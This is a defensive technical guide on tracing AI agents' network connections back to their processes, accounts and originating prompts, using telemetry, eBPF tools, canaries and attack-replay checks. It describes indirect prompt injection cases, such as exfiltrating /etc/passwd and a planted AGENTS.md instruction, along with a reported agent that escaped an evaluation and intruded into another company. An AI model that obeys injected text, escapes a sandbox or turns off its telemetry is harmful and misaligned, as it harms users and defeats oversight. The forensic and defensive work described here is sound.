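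If the agent hands the work to a sub-agent, the new token can contain one `act` claim inside another. The outer claim names the sub-agent now making the request, and the inner claim names the agent that delegated to it. The delegation chain is complete only if every agent asks for a new token. If an agent gives its own token to a sub-agent instead, the agent will appear to have done the work itself.

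Microsoft's agent tokens convey similar information in different fields. According to Microsoft, `azp` or `appid` contains the agent's application ID, while the meaning of `oid` depends on how the agent gets access:

| How the agent gets access | What `oid` identifies |
|---|---|
| A user delegates access | The user |
| The agent acts as an application | The agent's service identity |
| The agent uses a user account of its own | That account |

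Only the first case gives the team a person's name. The third case is easy to misread because a user account in the directory normally belongs to an employee. Additional claims describe the actor and the subject. Microsoft says the subject claims identify the party for whom an operation is ultimately performed, but a log that keeps only `oid` loses the distinction between actor and subject.

Delegation is good evidence of whose authority the agent used, but much weaker evidence of what that person knew. The developer may have approved access to the wiki last month without ever hearing of the page the agent read today. South also expects that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex.

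### Joining a service's log to a host record

The token is inside the encrypted connection, so Zeek can't read it, but the service can. If the company runs the service, it can log the token's two names alongside the client's address and port. Suppose the agent reads a page on an internal wiki:

```text
Wiki log      10:14:07  client 192.168.4.142:50218  sub=dev  act=coding-agent-17  GET /runbook
Host record   10:14:06  local  192.168.4.142:50218  pid=7240  account=dev  auid=dev  python
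```

The address and port match, and the times are a second apart. The host record adds the process and its place in the process tree, and the wiki's log adds the agent's name and the page. One socket can carry many requests, so several lines in the wiki's log may match a single host record.

Disagreements between the records can also suggest that something other than the agent used its token. If the wiki's log names `coding-agent-17` but process 7240 isn't part of that agent's process tree, another program may have copied the token. If the request came from an address where the agent never ran, the token may have been stolen. The server's log alone would look normal in both cases.

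The port is often missing from the service's log because many web servers record only the client's address by default. Adding it is usually a small configuration change. If a proxy or load balancer sits in front of the service, the team also needs that machine's log. Without ports, the team can match on address and time but may find several candidates. A request ID logged by both the agent and the service would avoid this problem.

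For outside services, the company depends on the fields the provider offers. GitHub marks an agent's entries in its audit log with the field `actor_is_agent`, and the fields `user` and `user_id` show whom the agent was acting for. This works for agents that GitHub can recognise, but a local agent that uploads code with the developer's own key or token looks like the developer.

GitHub's audit log also contains a hash of the access token used for an event. If each agent has its own token, the team can compute the same hash from the token on the laptop and search the log for it to find everything the agent did with that token. This separates the agent's actions from the developer's even when GitHub doesn't mark the entry as an agent's.

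Suppose the log shows that an agent proposed a change to the company's code and that the developer reviewed it. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied 121 archived documents on four coding agents, GitHub's controls and seven providers' terms. They found that GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change. The team would have to look at the review itself.

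Even an approval may not have come from a person. Farrag and Saber describe Cursor, a coding tool whose documentation allows an agent to approve changes below a risk threshold that someone configured earlier. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. The person responsible under a contract can therefore be different from the person who made a decision, and in this case perhaps no person made it. An investigator should say whether the evidence identifies the person responsible under the contract or the person who made the decision. Otherwise, the developer named on the account may be blamed for something they had little chance to prevent.

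### When the host belongs to someone else

These methods all need records from the machine that opened the connection. If an agent on an outside machine attacks the company, the security team has only its own logs and a remote address. That address may belong to a cloud provider or to another victim whose machine the agent was using.

An intrusion in July 2026 shows how this can happen between two organisations. Hugging Face runs a large site for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

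The agent belonged to OpenAI, whose technical report on the incident traces it to the company's internal cybersecurity work. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in the evaluation that the agent had escaped from. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

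According to a timeline from the security company Rescana, the agent tried to leave its isolated environment on 9 July, the intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face contained it on 13 July. OpenAI found supporting evidence in its internal logs on 18 and 19 July, five or six days after the containment. Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing whose agent it was, but only OpenAI had the records that linked the agent to its source.

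### Planting a marker for the provider to find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that connection deliberately. Most capable agents send what they read to a model at a remote provider, which logs it against a customer's account. If the victim can get the agent to read a unique piece of text, the provider can search its logs for that text. They call the text a *canary*. The procedure has four steps:

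1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places the canary where the agent will read it.
2. It notes the time *τ* at which the agent reads the canary and sends the canary to the providers, along with a time window from *τ* − *δ* to *τ* + *δ*. The margin *δ* allows for delays and clock differences.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs it logged during that window.
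4. A provider that finds a match identifies the session and the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the result to the authority for further investigation.

Placing the canary is easy if the agent accepts messages. For example, someone answering a scam agent could mention a made-up order number. It is harder with an intruding agent, which chooses where to go, so the defender has to guess its path. In a case like Hugging Face's, the defender could put a unique code in a file the agent is likely to open, with an alarm that records when it does. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the code and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

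The simplest canary is an exact string. It is meant for operators who aren't trying to hide, but they don't have to cooperate or even know about the search. Chocron and colleagues planted reference codes in synthetic conversations, and random identifiers in the replies of practice websites that an agent was trying to hack. Their search recovered every one, as expected of an exact text search. The harder question is whether the string reaches the model.

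Agents often clean up a web page before sending it to the model. In the tests with web pages, ordinary extraction programs kept almost all of the best-placed visible canaries. When a language model did the extraction, each of these canaries still got through more than 60% of the time. On the practice websites, filenames and visible text survived filtering better than hidden form fields and metadata, so a canary is best placed in something the agent needs to read.

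An innocent operator can also remove the string by accident, for instance with a privacy filter that strips out anything resembling a tracking number. In the hacking tests, such a filter reduced the number of canaries that reached the model, but it also removed useful information, which cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 46% to 27%.

Operators who want to avoid identification can rewrite everything the agent reads. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, which can survive rewording. When they planted five properties in a conversation and required three for a match, they recovered 96.4% of marked conversations, but 1.5% of unmarked ones also matched. If 10,000 sessions were active during the window, about 150 would be false matches. An operator who knew the list of possible properties could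 reduce the recovery rate to 19.2%. A provider can use such matches as a list to review, but can't identify an account from them alone.

An exact string can also produce a misleading match. A victim's own staff might paste the attacked server's logs into an AI model to analyse them, much as Hugging Face used AI to study its intrusion. If they used the same provider within the search window, the search would return the victim's account as well as the attacker's. A short window reduces this risk, as does telling the provider which accounts belong to the investigators.

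The tests used local data and models, so they don't show how quickly real providers would respond or which requests they would accept. The method also requires the provider to still have the relevant logs. It can't find agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. If the agent reaches the model through a reseller, the model's developer may find only the reseller's account, and the reseller would then have to search its own logs.

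A successful search ends with an account at the provider, and that account may belong to a whole company. If the company's staff share one access key, the provider can't tell which of them ran the agent, so the company has to look for the person in its own host records. However, the provider has the text the model received just before it acted, which the host records lack.

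## Linking a connection to the instruction that caused it

A host record can name the right process, account and person and still suggest the wrong reason for a connection. Suppose the developer types one request at 10:14, asking the agent to read the release notes at docs.example.com and update an HTTP library. The agent fetches pages inside its own process, pid 7240, and keeps running overnight. By the next morning, Zeek has logged four connections from that process:

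| Time | Remote service | What led to the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:07 | docs.example.com | The developer gave this address |
| 10:14:19 | pypi.org | The model decided to check the newest version number |
| 10:14:31 | notes.example.net | A comment on the documentation page said that fuller notes were there |
| 02:00:00 | docs.example.com | The agent had set itself a nightly reminder to look for changes |

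The developer chose only the first of the four connections. The package lookup was a sensible step towards what the developer wanted, but the developer had never heard of notes.example.net and was asleep when the reminder went off. The host records correctly give the same process, account and login identifier for all four connections, so someone reading them might wrongly conclude that the developer visited three sites and went back to one of them at two in the morning.

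The visit to notes.example.net could be harmless, or it could be the start of a prompt injection. An injection here would be *indirect*, meaning that the planted text reaches the model through something a tool returns. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's prompt, the laptop or the model.

### What the agent's own log records

The agent's log is the first place to look, because the program that writes it already has the prompt. Anthropic documents an export for Claude Code that gives each prompt a `prompt.id` and attaches it to every event until the next prompt. A `session.id` covers the whole session, and a `tool_use_id` identifies one tool call. The export is off by default. Even when it is on, it leaves out the text of prompts, commands and results unless the team asks for them. To investigate connections, a team needs roughly these settings, plus the address of its log server:

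```text
CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1
OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER=otlp
CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA=1    # detailed traces
OTEL_TRACES_EXPORTER=otlp
OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1                  # text of prompts
OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1                  # commands and web addresses
OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1                  # text that tools return
```

If the agent in the example were Claude Code, the log would contain the three morning fetches under one `prompt.id`. Each entry would include the time, duration and requested web address, so the team could match the fetch to its Zeek flow by time and server name. To explain the visit to notes.example.net, the team would also need the text that the tools returned. Without it, the log would show that the agent read the documentation page and then fetched notes.example.net, but not the comment that connects them. Claude Code cuts returned text at 60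 KB by default and single arguments at 512 characters, so a long page or address may be incomplete.

Shell commands are easier to match than fetches inside the process. When tracing is on, Claude Code starts each command with an environment variable that identifies the tool call:

```text
TRACEPARENT=00-9f2c41d07be84a36b5d1c0e87a6f2b13-51ab0c9e3d7f6284-01
```

The longer number identifies the trace, which in an interactive session begins with a prompt, and the shorter one identifies the step that ran the command. Programs that the command starts normally inherit the variable, so a collector that copies it each time a program starts can tie even a package installer's helper to one tool call without comparing timestamps. The variable is probably the best link available to a team that already records process starts. However, Claude Code doesn't set it by default when its model traffic goes through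 a custom address, such as a company gateway. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` turns it back on.

Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns that it starts itself, so an investigator could easily mistake a 02:00 reminder for a prompt that someone typed. A settings file in the repository that the agent is working on can turn off the log's export unless an administrator has fixed the setting elsewhere, and the evidence of what the agent did could then be lost.

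Claude Code's software also runs inside agents that other companies build. Anthropic warns that in these agents, a failed telemetry export raises no error in the application by default, and killing the process loses any events not yet exported. The software normally exports logs every five seconds. If an agent serves many people, the identity fields contain the service's credential rather than the identity of the person who made the request, unless the company adds that identity to each request. Anthropic's desktop app telemetry includes the operating system's login name. A team can match this name to the account in a host record, but can't use it to distinguish two sessions under the same account.

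Other agents may use different field names. OpenTelemetry, the open standard behind Claude Code's export, defines shared names such as `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is still marked "Development", so a join that relies on these conventions may break when they change.

### AgentSight

Some agents keep no usable log, and a compromised agent might write a false one. *AgentSight* describes a tool that captures the prompt from outside the agent by attaching eBPF probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt data in libraries such as OpenSSL. The tool copies each request the agent sends to the model just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. Other probes record program starts, file opens and connections by the agent and its descendant processes.

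AgentSight then links a model's reply to later system events using several clues:

- **Process tree:** the event came from the agent or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event came soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply appears again in a system call.

A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

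If the agent had run curl to check the package version, all these clues would point to the same reply. They are weaker for a fetch inside the agent's own process. The `connect` call contains a numerical address, which won't directly match `pypi.org` in the reply. AgentSight would also need the name lookup or the decrypted web request.

The time window also predictably misses delayed connections. If Claude Code waits ten seconds for the developer to approve a command, the connection falls outside even the longest window. So does a connection that a build script opens three minutes after it starts. The process tree still shows that the agent was responsible, but not which of its replies led to the connection, unless the arguments match.

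When several agents work at once, the window can contain replies to more than one of them. Suppose six sub-agents share one process and each gets a reply every five seconds on average, at unrelated times. When one of them opens a connection, the other five are together getting an average of one reply per second. The chance that at least one of those replies falls in the half second before the connection is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. A 100-millisecond window reduces that chance to about 10% but misses more of the slow calls.

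In the paper's prompt injection test, the agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt led it to read the laptop's account file, `/etc/passwd`, and send the contents to another server. The command looked like a normal build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, keeping the whole sequence from the first page fetch to the upload. The second model gave the sequence a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

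That result shows that the method can work on an attack from start to finish, but not how often the links are right. The researchers reported one constructed case and no count of correct and incorrect links. A file of account names going to an unknown server is also much easier to recognise as unwanted than a visit to notes.example.net.

AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average over three tasks, from 0.4% for compiling a repository to 4.9% for writing code. The researchers ran each task three times with the tool and three times without. The writing task took only about 23 seconds, and an agent's work varies from run to run, so its one-second difference is weak evidence of a slowdown.

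Programs with their own encryption code, as many Go programs have, need different probes. If the probes are in the wrong place, the trace will contain the agent's files and connections but no prompts, so the problem is fairly easy to notice.

### Labels that outlast the process

In the example, the reminder ran inside the agent. Suppose instead that the agent had written a script, added it to cron, the standard Linux scheduler, and then exited. At 02:00, cron would start a shell to run the script, which would open the connection. The process tree would lead back to cron. AgentSight passes on events only from the agent and its descendants, so its trace wouldn't include this connection.

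Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, try to keep the link by attaching a label to everything the agent touches. Their tool also reads model traffic before encryption, but it looks for prompts inside the kernel and gives each new independent prompt a number. The number then spreads by fixed rules:

| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| A process sends a new prompt to a model | The sending thread and its encrypted connection get a new label |
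| A labelled process starts another | The child inherits the label |
| A labelled process writes a file | AgentLoupe stores the label with the file |
| Another process opens or runs that file | That process takes the label |
| A labelled process connects or sends data | AgentLoupe stores the label with the socket |
| A process receives data from a labelled socket | That process takes the label |

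In the cron job case, the script gets the label when the agent writes the script. The scheduled processes inherit the label when they open and run the script, and they pass it to the connection. This works no matter how much time has passed or whether the agent is still running.

Bao and colleagues tested this on two cases. In one, an agent wrote a script and a scheduled job, and the job later opened a connection that would give an attacker control of a shell. AgentLoupe linked the connection to the session that had created the script. In the other, an agent in one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance about a project. A later session read the file and ran a command that its user hadn't requested. AgentLoupe used the label on the file to link the two sessions.

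The scheduled job's trace contained 165 log entries from five model interactions, which Bao and colleagues describe as a single session chain, so it is unclear how precisely the label picked out one interaction among the five. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. The confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90 in the two cases were generated by their tool's second model and are not error rates.

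They also argue that AgentSight would fail on both cases. This follows plausibly from AgentSight's published design, because neither case keeps the process tree intact and both involve long delays. But they ran AgentSight only to compare overheads and list a direct comparison on such cases as future work. These are the slowdowns they measured, averaged over five runs:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
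|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The negative figure means that compiling was slightly faster with the probes than without them, so differences of a few tenths of a percent are probably noise. Spreading the labels accounts for nearly all of AgentLoupe's overhead when compiling, which makes sense because a build starts many programs and opens many files.

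*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a narrower set of events. The tool marks processes and ordinary files linked to an agent, but it doesn't read prompts or record network endpoints. For the cron job, it could show that the 02:00 process had read a file from the agent. The team would need socket records for the connection and another source for the prompt.

Agent-Warden reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods, on both processor types tested, and slowed the machines by 0.2% to 3.5%. The runs repeated one scripted sequence, so they show that the rules work consistently but don't test the tool on a developer's ordinary work.

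Cui and colleagues also deliberately accept some false links. When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes associated with the mark even if the parent never used the child's output. This keeps very short-lived helpers connected to the agent, but it also connects other things.

File marks held in kernel memory can disappear when the machine restarts, or when it runs short of memory and the kernel drops its record of the file. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would probably erase them too. A scheduled job that the agent created would survive on disk, and its next connection would look unrelated to any agent. A team that uses labels should therefore save the links to permanent storage and record each restart with them.

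### Dependency explosion

Labels that spread through files can reach far beyond the agent. If the agent edits a configuration file and the developer opens it the next day, AgentLoupe's rules apply the label to the developer's editor and anything the editor starts. If the developer then runs a package installer from the editor's terminal, its downloads may carry the label of the previous day's prompt. AgentLoupe can let labels expire after a set time and ignore listed files, but too short a limit would also lose the link to the nightly job.

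Security researchers have had this problem since long before agents. They use host records to draw a *provenance graph*, in which processes, files and sockets are points and an arrow shows where information may have flowed. If the records show only that a process read several things and then wrote several others, any output might depend on any earlier input. In the example, the graph looks like this:

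```text
INPUTS                                        OUTPUTS
10:14:05 developer's prompt --+          +--> 10:14:07 docs.example.com
10:14:08 documentation page --+          +--> 10:14:19 pypi.org
10:14:20 package list --------+-> agent -+--> 10:14:31 notes.example.net
10:14:32 migration notes -----+          +--> 10:14:40 nightly reminder
```

The fetch of the documentation has one earlier input, the package lookup has two, the visit to notes.example.net has three and the reminder has four. That makes ten possible dependencies for four actions. If the agent keeps alternating between reading and acting, *n* rounds give

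1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

possible dependencies, which is 5,050 after a hundred rounds. This growth is called *dependency explosion*. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), such graphs can have over a million links, while a survey of technical managers put the ideal number for an analyst at about 10 to 100.

Like the agent, a browser has many inputs (pages) and many outputs (files). *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a case in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and downloaded a malicious program. The browser had been open for a while, and an ordinary audit log produced a graph with 225 connections, any of which could have been the one that supplied the file.

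The connection nearest in time to the file's creation was the wrong one. It went to Google, and 21 other harmless connections were active after the browser visited the malicious page and before it wrote the file. The browser had queued the file to write later, much as an agent may queue a tool call while it waits for approval. This delay is a good reason not to trust AgentSight's time window on its own.

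Lee and colleagues addressed this by splitting a long-running program into *units*, each of which handles one piece of work. They examined 94 programs, including web servers, browsers and email clients, and found that all of them had a main loop that takes an event, handles it and waits for the next. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a unit and records when one unit hands work to another through memory. In the phishing case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 links to 23, and the remaining links included the right email and website.

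Splitting a program in the wrong place can remove the link between an event and its cause. Lee and colleagues compared BEEP with an earlier method that split the process at each network read. The earlier method reduced the graph to 145 links, but the graph no longer connected the phishing email to the malicious program.

*MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues) found that treating each pass through a loop as a unit often made the units too small to be useful. Five minutes of browsing produced thousands of points in the graph, because every scroll and mouse movement had its own unit. BEEP also has to learn from trial runs how units pass work to one another. Ma and colleagues had left the browser's "Go back" button out of those runs, which broke the chain between units. In their own system, a developer marks the parts of the program's data that represent a meaningful task, such as a browser tab or a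 website. An investigator can then view the same activity by tab or by site.

### A prompt as the unit of work

An agent has some obvious places to split:

| Unit | How it groups the four connections | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole process | All four together | Everything the agent has ever read is a candidate |
| One prompt | The morning's three together, the 02:00 fetch apart | The developer's request and the comment on the page share a unit |
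| One model reply | Each apart | The reply may depend on text from much earlier |

A prompt is probably the best unit to start with in most investigations. Like Ma and colleagues' browser tab, it corresponds to something a person set out to do, and it is easy to find because both Claude Code's log and AgentLoupe already mark it. A team can look at single replies within the prompt when it needs to know which text came just before a connection.

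But prompts don't separate an agent's work as cleanly as tabs separate web pages. The runtime normally sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new prompt. If the documentation page contained a planted instruction, the model could follow it an hour later while working on an unrelated request. An investigator who searched only the later prompt's unit would miss the page.

AgentLoupe handles part of this by giving each new prompt a label that points to the previous one, so an investigator can follow the pointer when the newer prompt doesn't explain the connection. The same approach works with an ordinary log. The team searches for the remote name in the current prompt's events, then in earlier prompts in the session, and then in files that the agent read from previous sessions. If `notes.example.net` first appears in the text of the documentation page, that is strong evidence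 that the agent got the address there, but weaker evidence that the page caused the visit, since the model might have been looking for migration notes anyway.

### Causal order and intent

Even a perfect label would show only which prompt or reply came before a connection. For the nightly fetch, a correct label leads back to the developer's request at 10:14. The agent would not have set the reminder without that request, but the developer never asked for a nightly check. The kernel has no record of whether the developer would have wanted one.

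*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what influenced an action and what justified it. A tool's output can affect a decision without being a good reason for it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In the example, the comment on the documentation page influenced the visit to notes.example.net. Whether it justified the visit depends on what the developer had asked for and what the comment actually offered.

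Approval records give the team some evidence of what the developer wanted. Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event with the source of each permission. The value `user_temporary` normally means the user chose "Yes" when asked, while `config` means a rule, a permission mode or an earlier choice allowed the call automatically. If the visit to notes.example.net has the value `user_temporary`, the developer probably saw and accepted the request, though perhaps without knowing that the address came from a stranger's comment. In sessions without the interactive interface, later calls that match an earlier choice get the same value, so it may not represent a new decision.

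Explaining an action is also different from permitting one. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime whose records can show why it allowed an action but never count as permission for another. The paper warns that complete evidence is not a measure of safety.

Zhang's runtime also records what it is about to do before it contacts an outside service. If the agent crashes halfway, the record survives with its outcome marked as unknown. This would help with short connections, because an agent that logs a call only after the call finishes may leave a flow in Zeek with no matching entry. However, an administrator with access to the database can change the records. Wang and colleagues found reports of tamper protection for few of the systems they surveyed.

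### Replaying the decision

One way to find out whether a web page caused a tool call is to ask the model again with the page's influence reduced. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use this to block indirect prompt injection while an agent is running. They call a tool call *intent-supported* if the user's task and the history justify it, and *observation-driven* if it needed more influence from outside text than the task warrants. AttriGuard checks each call as follows:

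1. The agent reads the original tool results and proposes a call.
2. A language model rewrites those results to keep the facts but weaken any instructions. It turns structured data into plain sentences and "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent's model chooses its next action again, with the same user task and the same earlier actions but the rewritten results.
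4. If an equivalent call appears, AttriGuard runs the original one. If not, it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

AttriGuard keeps the earlier actions fixed and repeats only one decision, so the two versions are much less likely to diverge by chance. If the second version ran freely from the start, small harmless differences in planning could add up until its calls no longer matched the original ones, even with no attack in the text.

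He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the *control effect* of the outside text on a call *c*:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the model proposes the call after reading the original text, and *p*₀(*c*) is the probability when the text supplies only facts. If the two are 0.90 and 0.85, the control effect is about 0.06, and the call hardly depended on any instructions in the text. If they are 0.90 and 0.01, the effect is about 4.5. These probabilities usually aren't available for commercial models, so AttriGuard makes one comparison, checking whether the model still proposes the call when the text supplies only facts.

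In the example, the model should still fetch the documentation after the rewriting, because the developer gave the address. It would probably still look up the package too, since updating a library involves finding its newest version. The visit to notes.example.net is harder to predict. If the comment contained a command, the rewriting should weaken it. If it only mentioned that fuller notes were available there, the rewritten version would be nearly the same, and the model might well visit the site again.

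AttriGuard failed this way in He and colleagues' own tests. It stopped every attack from four fixed sets of prompts on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents. The researchers then let an attacker who knew the defence try up to 200 versions of each attack on a sample of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (6.56%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six (9.84%) with Llama 3.3. In all of them the goal was to make the agent visit a particular website, and a mild hint that the site had more information was enough. Other defences did much worse, with attacks succeeding 25% to 82% of the time. But AttriGuard's remaining weakness is with ordinary web visits, which are what a team sees in its network records.

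He and colleagues argue that AttriGuard doesn't misattribute these calls, because looking up more information can be a reasonable part of the user's task. If the developer asked for an update and the agent read some extra notes, the visit may indeed serve the developer's purpose even though an attacker suggested it. For the same reason, they exclude cases where the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list in a file. An attacker who can edit the list can then choose the agent's actions, and those actions would appear consistent with the request on replay.

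The check is also slow and sometimes blocks legitimate work. With Gemini, AttriGuard increased the time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds. With Llama, it reduced the share of travel-planning tasks that the agent completed by roughly 20 percentage points when there was no attack. Those tasks needed up to 18 tool calls, and at each call the two versions could differ for trivial reasons.

Investigators could adapt the method to a connection that has already happened, although He and colleagues didn't test this. They would need the full text that the model received and access to the same version of the model. They could then ask the model for its next action twenty times with the comment included in the documentation page and twenty times with it removed. If the model chose notes.example.net in 18 of the runs with the comment and 1 of the runs without it, the comment almost certainly affected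 the choice. Repeated runs are better than a single replay because a model can choose differently even when the input is the same.

Removing one text at a time can still miss a cause. Suppose both the documentation page and the package's description had recommended notes.example.net. If the team removed only one, the other would still lead the agent there, so neither would appear to have had an effect. The team would have to remove both together, so it would first need to find every place where the agent read the address.

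## Testing an attribution and stating how certain it is

Replaying a decision tests one link for one connection, so a team also needs to measure how often its whole system is right. Published work doesn't provide this figure, because neither Haas and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues measured how often their links were correct. The team can measure it on its own machines by making connections whose causes it already knows.

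### Making connections with known causes

The test needs a small web server inside the company's network, placed so that the server and Zeek record the same client address and port. Each test request uses a separate connection and asks for a page with a unique random code, such as `https://test.example.com/k7f3q9`. The server logs the code, the time, and the client's address and port, which identify the flow in Zeek's log. On the test machine, a short script logs the code and its process ID, start time and account. It then replaces itself with curl, which keeps the same process ID. Joining the two logs by code gives the true process for each flow without using the collectors or matching rules under test.

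The codes can also supply the true instruction. The team puts one code in the developer's prompt, another in a comment on a page that the agent will read, and a third in a nightly reminder. A model can't guess a random code, so a request containing the second one must have got its address from the page. (This doesn't show why the model decided to use the address.)

These cases cover most of the arrangements that cause trouble:

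| Case | How to produce it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agent runs curl on the laptop | curl |
| Containerised | The agent runs curl in a container with address translation | curl in that container |
| Proxied | The agent runs curl in a sandbox behind a local proxy | curl, not the proxy |
| Brief | curl closes its connection within 0.2 seconds | curl |
| Long-lived | The agent opens a connection before the collector starts and holds it for an hour | The agent |
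| Simultaneous | The agent and a person each run curl against the same address | A different curl for each flow |
| Unrecorded | Someone stops the collector and then runs curl | No process found |

The last case checks that the system leaves a flow unmatched when it has no evidence.

It would be easier to take the truth from flows that the system has already matched, but this would leave out the flows it finds hardest. Huang and Yang measured the effect of a similar shortcut. They recorded visits to 61 websites and used the browser's own records to link each flow to a visit. They then applied a common labelling rule, which keeps a flow only if its server name matches the website's domain. Only 13.58% of the flows survived. One classifier trained on the survivors scored 82.05% when tested on other survivors, but 39.18% when tested on all the flows. (The score was balanced accuracy, which gives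 every website equal weight.)

*A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes HERA, a tool that uses a truth file to label network flows. Each row has a start and end time, a protocol, the source and destination addresses and ports, and a label. The team can use the same layout and add columns for the process, account and instruction. HERA labels any flow missing from the file as benign, but the team should label such flows "unknown" because other programs on the test machine also use the network.

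The team should log what the agent did in each run rather than assume it followed the script. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the files left by OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. Given the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw could either create a scheduled job or edit a text file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. A test that expected the job would wrongly count the edit as a miss.

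The test setup can also distort the result. Canale and Soulis used an AI coding agent to run their tests. In a first run, Agent Detector traced a test's MCP server back to that coding agent, which was the server's ancestor but not part of the experiment. They fixed this by starting each test through a launcher that exited immediately. Such a launcher should go above the agent being tested, because one between the agent and its tools would cut the process tree that the test is meant to follow.

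The team should start the connections at random times, include some during builds, and set aside some cases that nobody uses to adjust the system.

### Coverage, uniqueness, correctness and delay

Suppose the test produces *N* flows. The system finds at least one candidate process for *A* of them and exactly one for *U*, and that one is right for *C*. Then:

- coverage = *A*/*N*
- unique attribution = *U*/*N*
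- correctness = *C*/*U*
- delay = time of the system's final answer − time the flow began

The team should calculate these figures separately for processes, accounts and instructions. It should also state the denominator, since the 88.53% that Haas and colleagues report for unique processes is *U*/*A*. When the system lists several candidates, the team can count how often the list includes the true one.

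An average delay would leave out flows that never get an answer. It is better to report the share of all *N* flows that have an answer within, say, ten seconds, a minute and an hour. The shorter limits matter for a system that blocks connections, which can't wait an hour as an investigator can.

Here are invented results for 1,000 flows:

| Case | Flows | At least one candidate | Exactly one candidate | That candidate is right |
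|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 300 | 298 | 290 | 287 |
| Containerised | 200 | 190 | 180 | 171 |
| Proxied | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Brief | 150 | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| Long-lived | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 958 | 920 | 597 |

Coverage is 95.8% and unique attribution is 92.0%, but correctness is only 597/920, or 64.9%. The system named the proxy for every proxied flow, so the row with perfect coverage has no right answers. (If the question were which process held the socket, all 300 would be right. The team has to settle the question before it scores the test.)

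If the team changes the system to report "relay, cause unknown" for proxied flows, and counts those flows as having no candidate, coverage falls to 65.8% while correctness rises to 597/620, or 96.3%. An investigator would be much better off with the changed system, although it scores worse on the measure that Haas and colleagues report in their abstract.

The totals also depend on how many flows of each kind the team chose to generate, so separate results for each kind are more useful. The team can weight these by the mix in its own traffic.

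The people who interpret the records need testing too. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review by the US standards agency NIST, notes that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information. A manager could add a few test connections to the normal queue without telling the investigators, and have two people examine some of those connections separately.

### What a small test can show

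Suppose the system correctly attributes 57 of 60 test flows. The observed accuracy is 95%, but an exact 95% confidence interval (Clopper–Pearson, which Canale and Soulis also use) runs from 86% to 99%, so the system could plausibly be wrong about one flow in seven.

A perfect score has an interval too. If all *n* answers are right, its lower end is

0.025^(1/*n*)

If a method gets 12 out of 12 test cases right, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74%, the figure that Canale and Soulis report for Agent Detector. With 60 out of 60 right, the lower end is 94%. Raising it above 99% would take 368 right answers out of 368.

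The calculation assumes that the flows are independent. Sixty fetches from one agent session share the same settings, software version and load, so they may provide little more evidence than a single fetch. Spreading the fetches over several machines and days makes the interval more believable.

### How errors combine

An investigation that ends with a person or an instruction depends on several links. Suppose a test gives these invented rates, each measured only on flows for which the earlier links were right:

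| Link | Right answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| Flow to process | 97% |
| Process to account | 99% |
| Account to person | 90% |
| Process to instruction | 80% |

The system then identifies the right process, account and person for 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 86% of flows, and the right process and instruction for 0.97 × 0.80 ≈ 78%. If errors about the person and the instruction are unrelated, all four are right for about 69% of flows, so about three findings in ten contain a mistake even though each link is at least 80% accurate.

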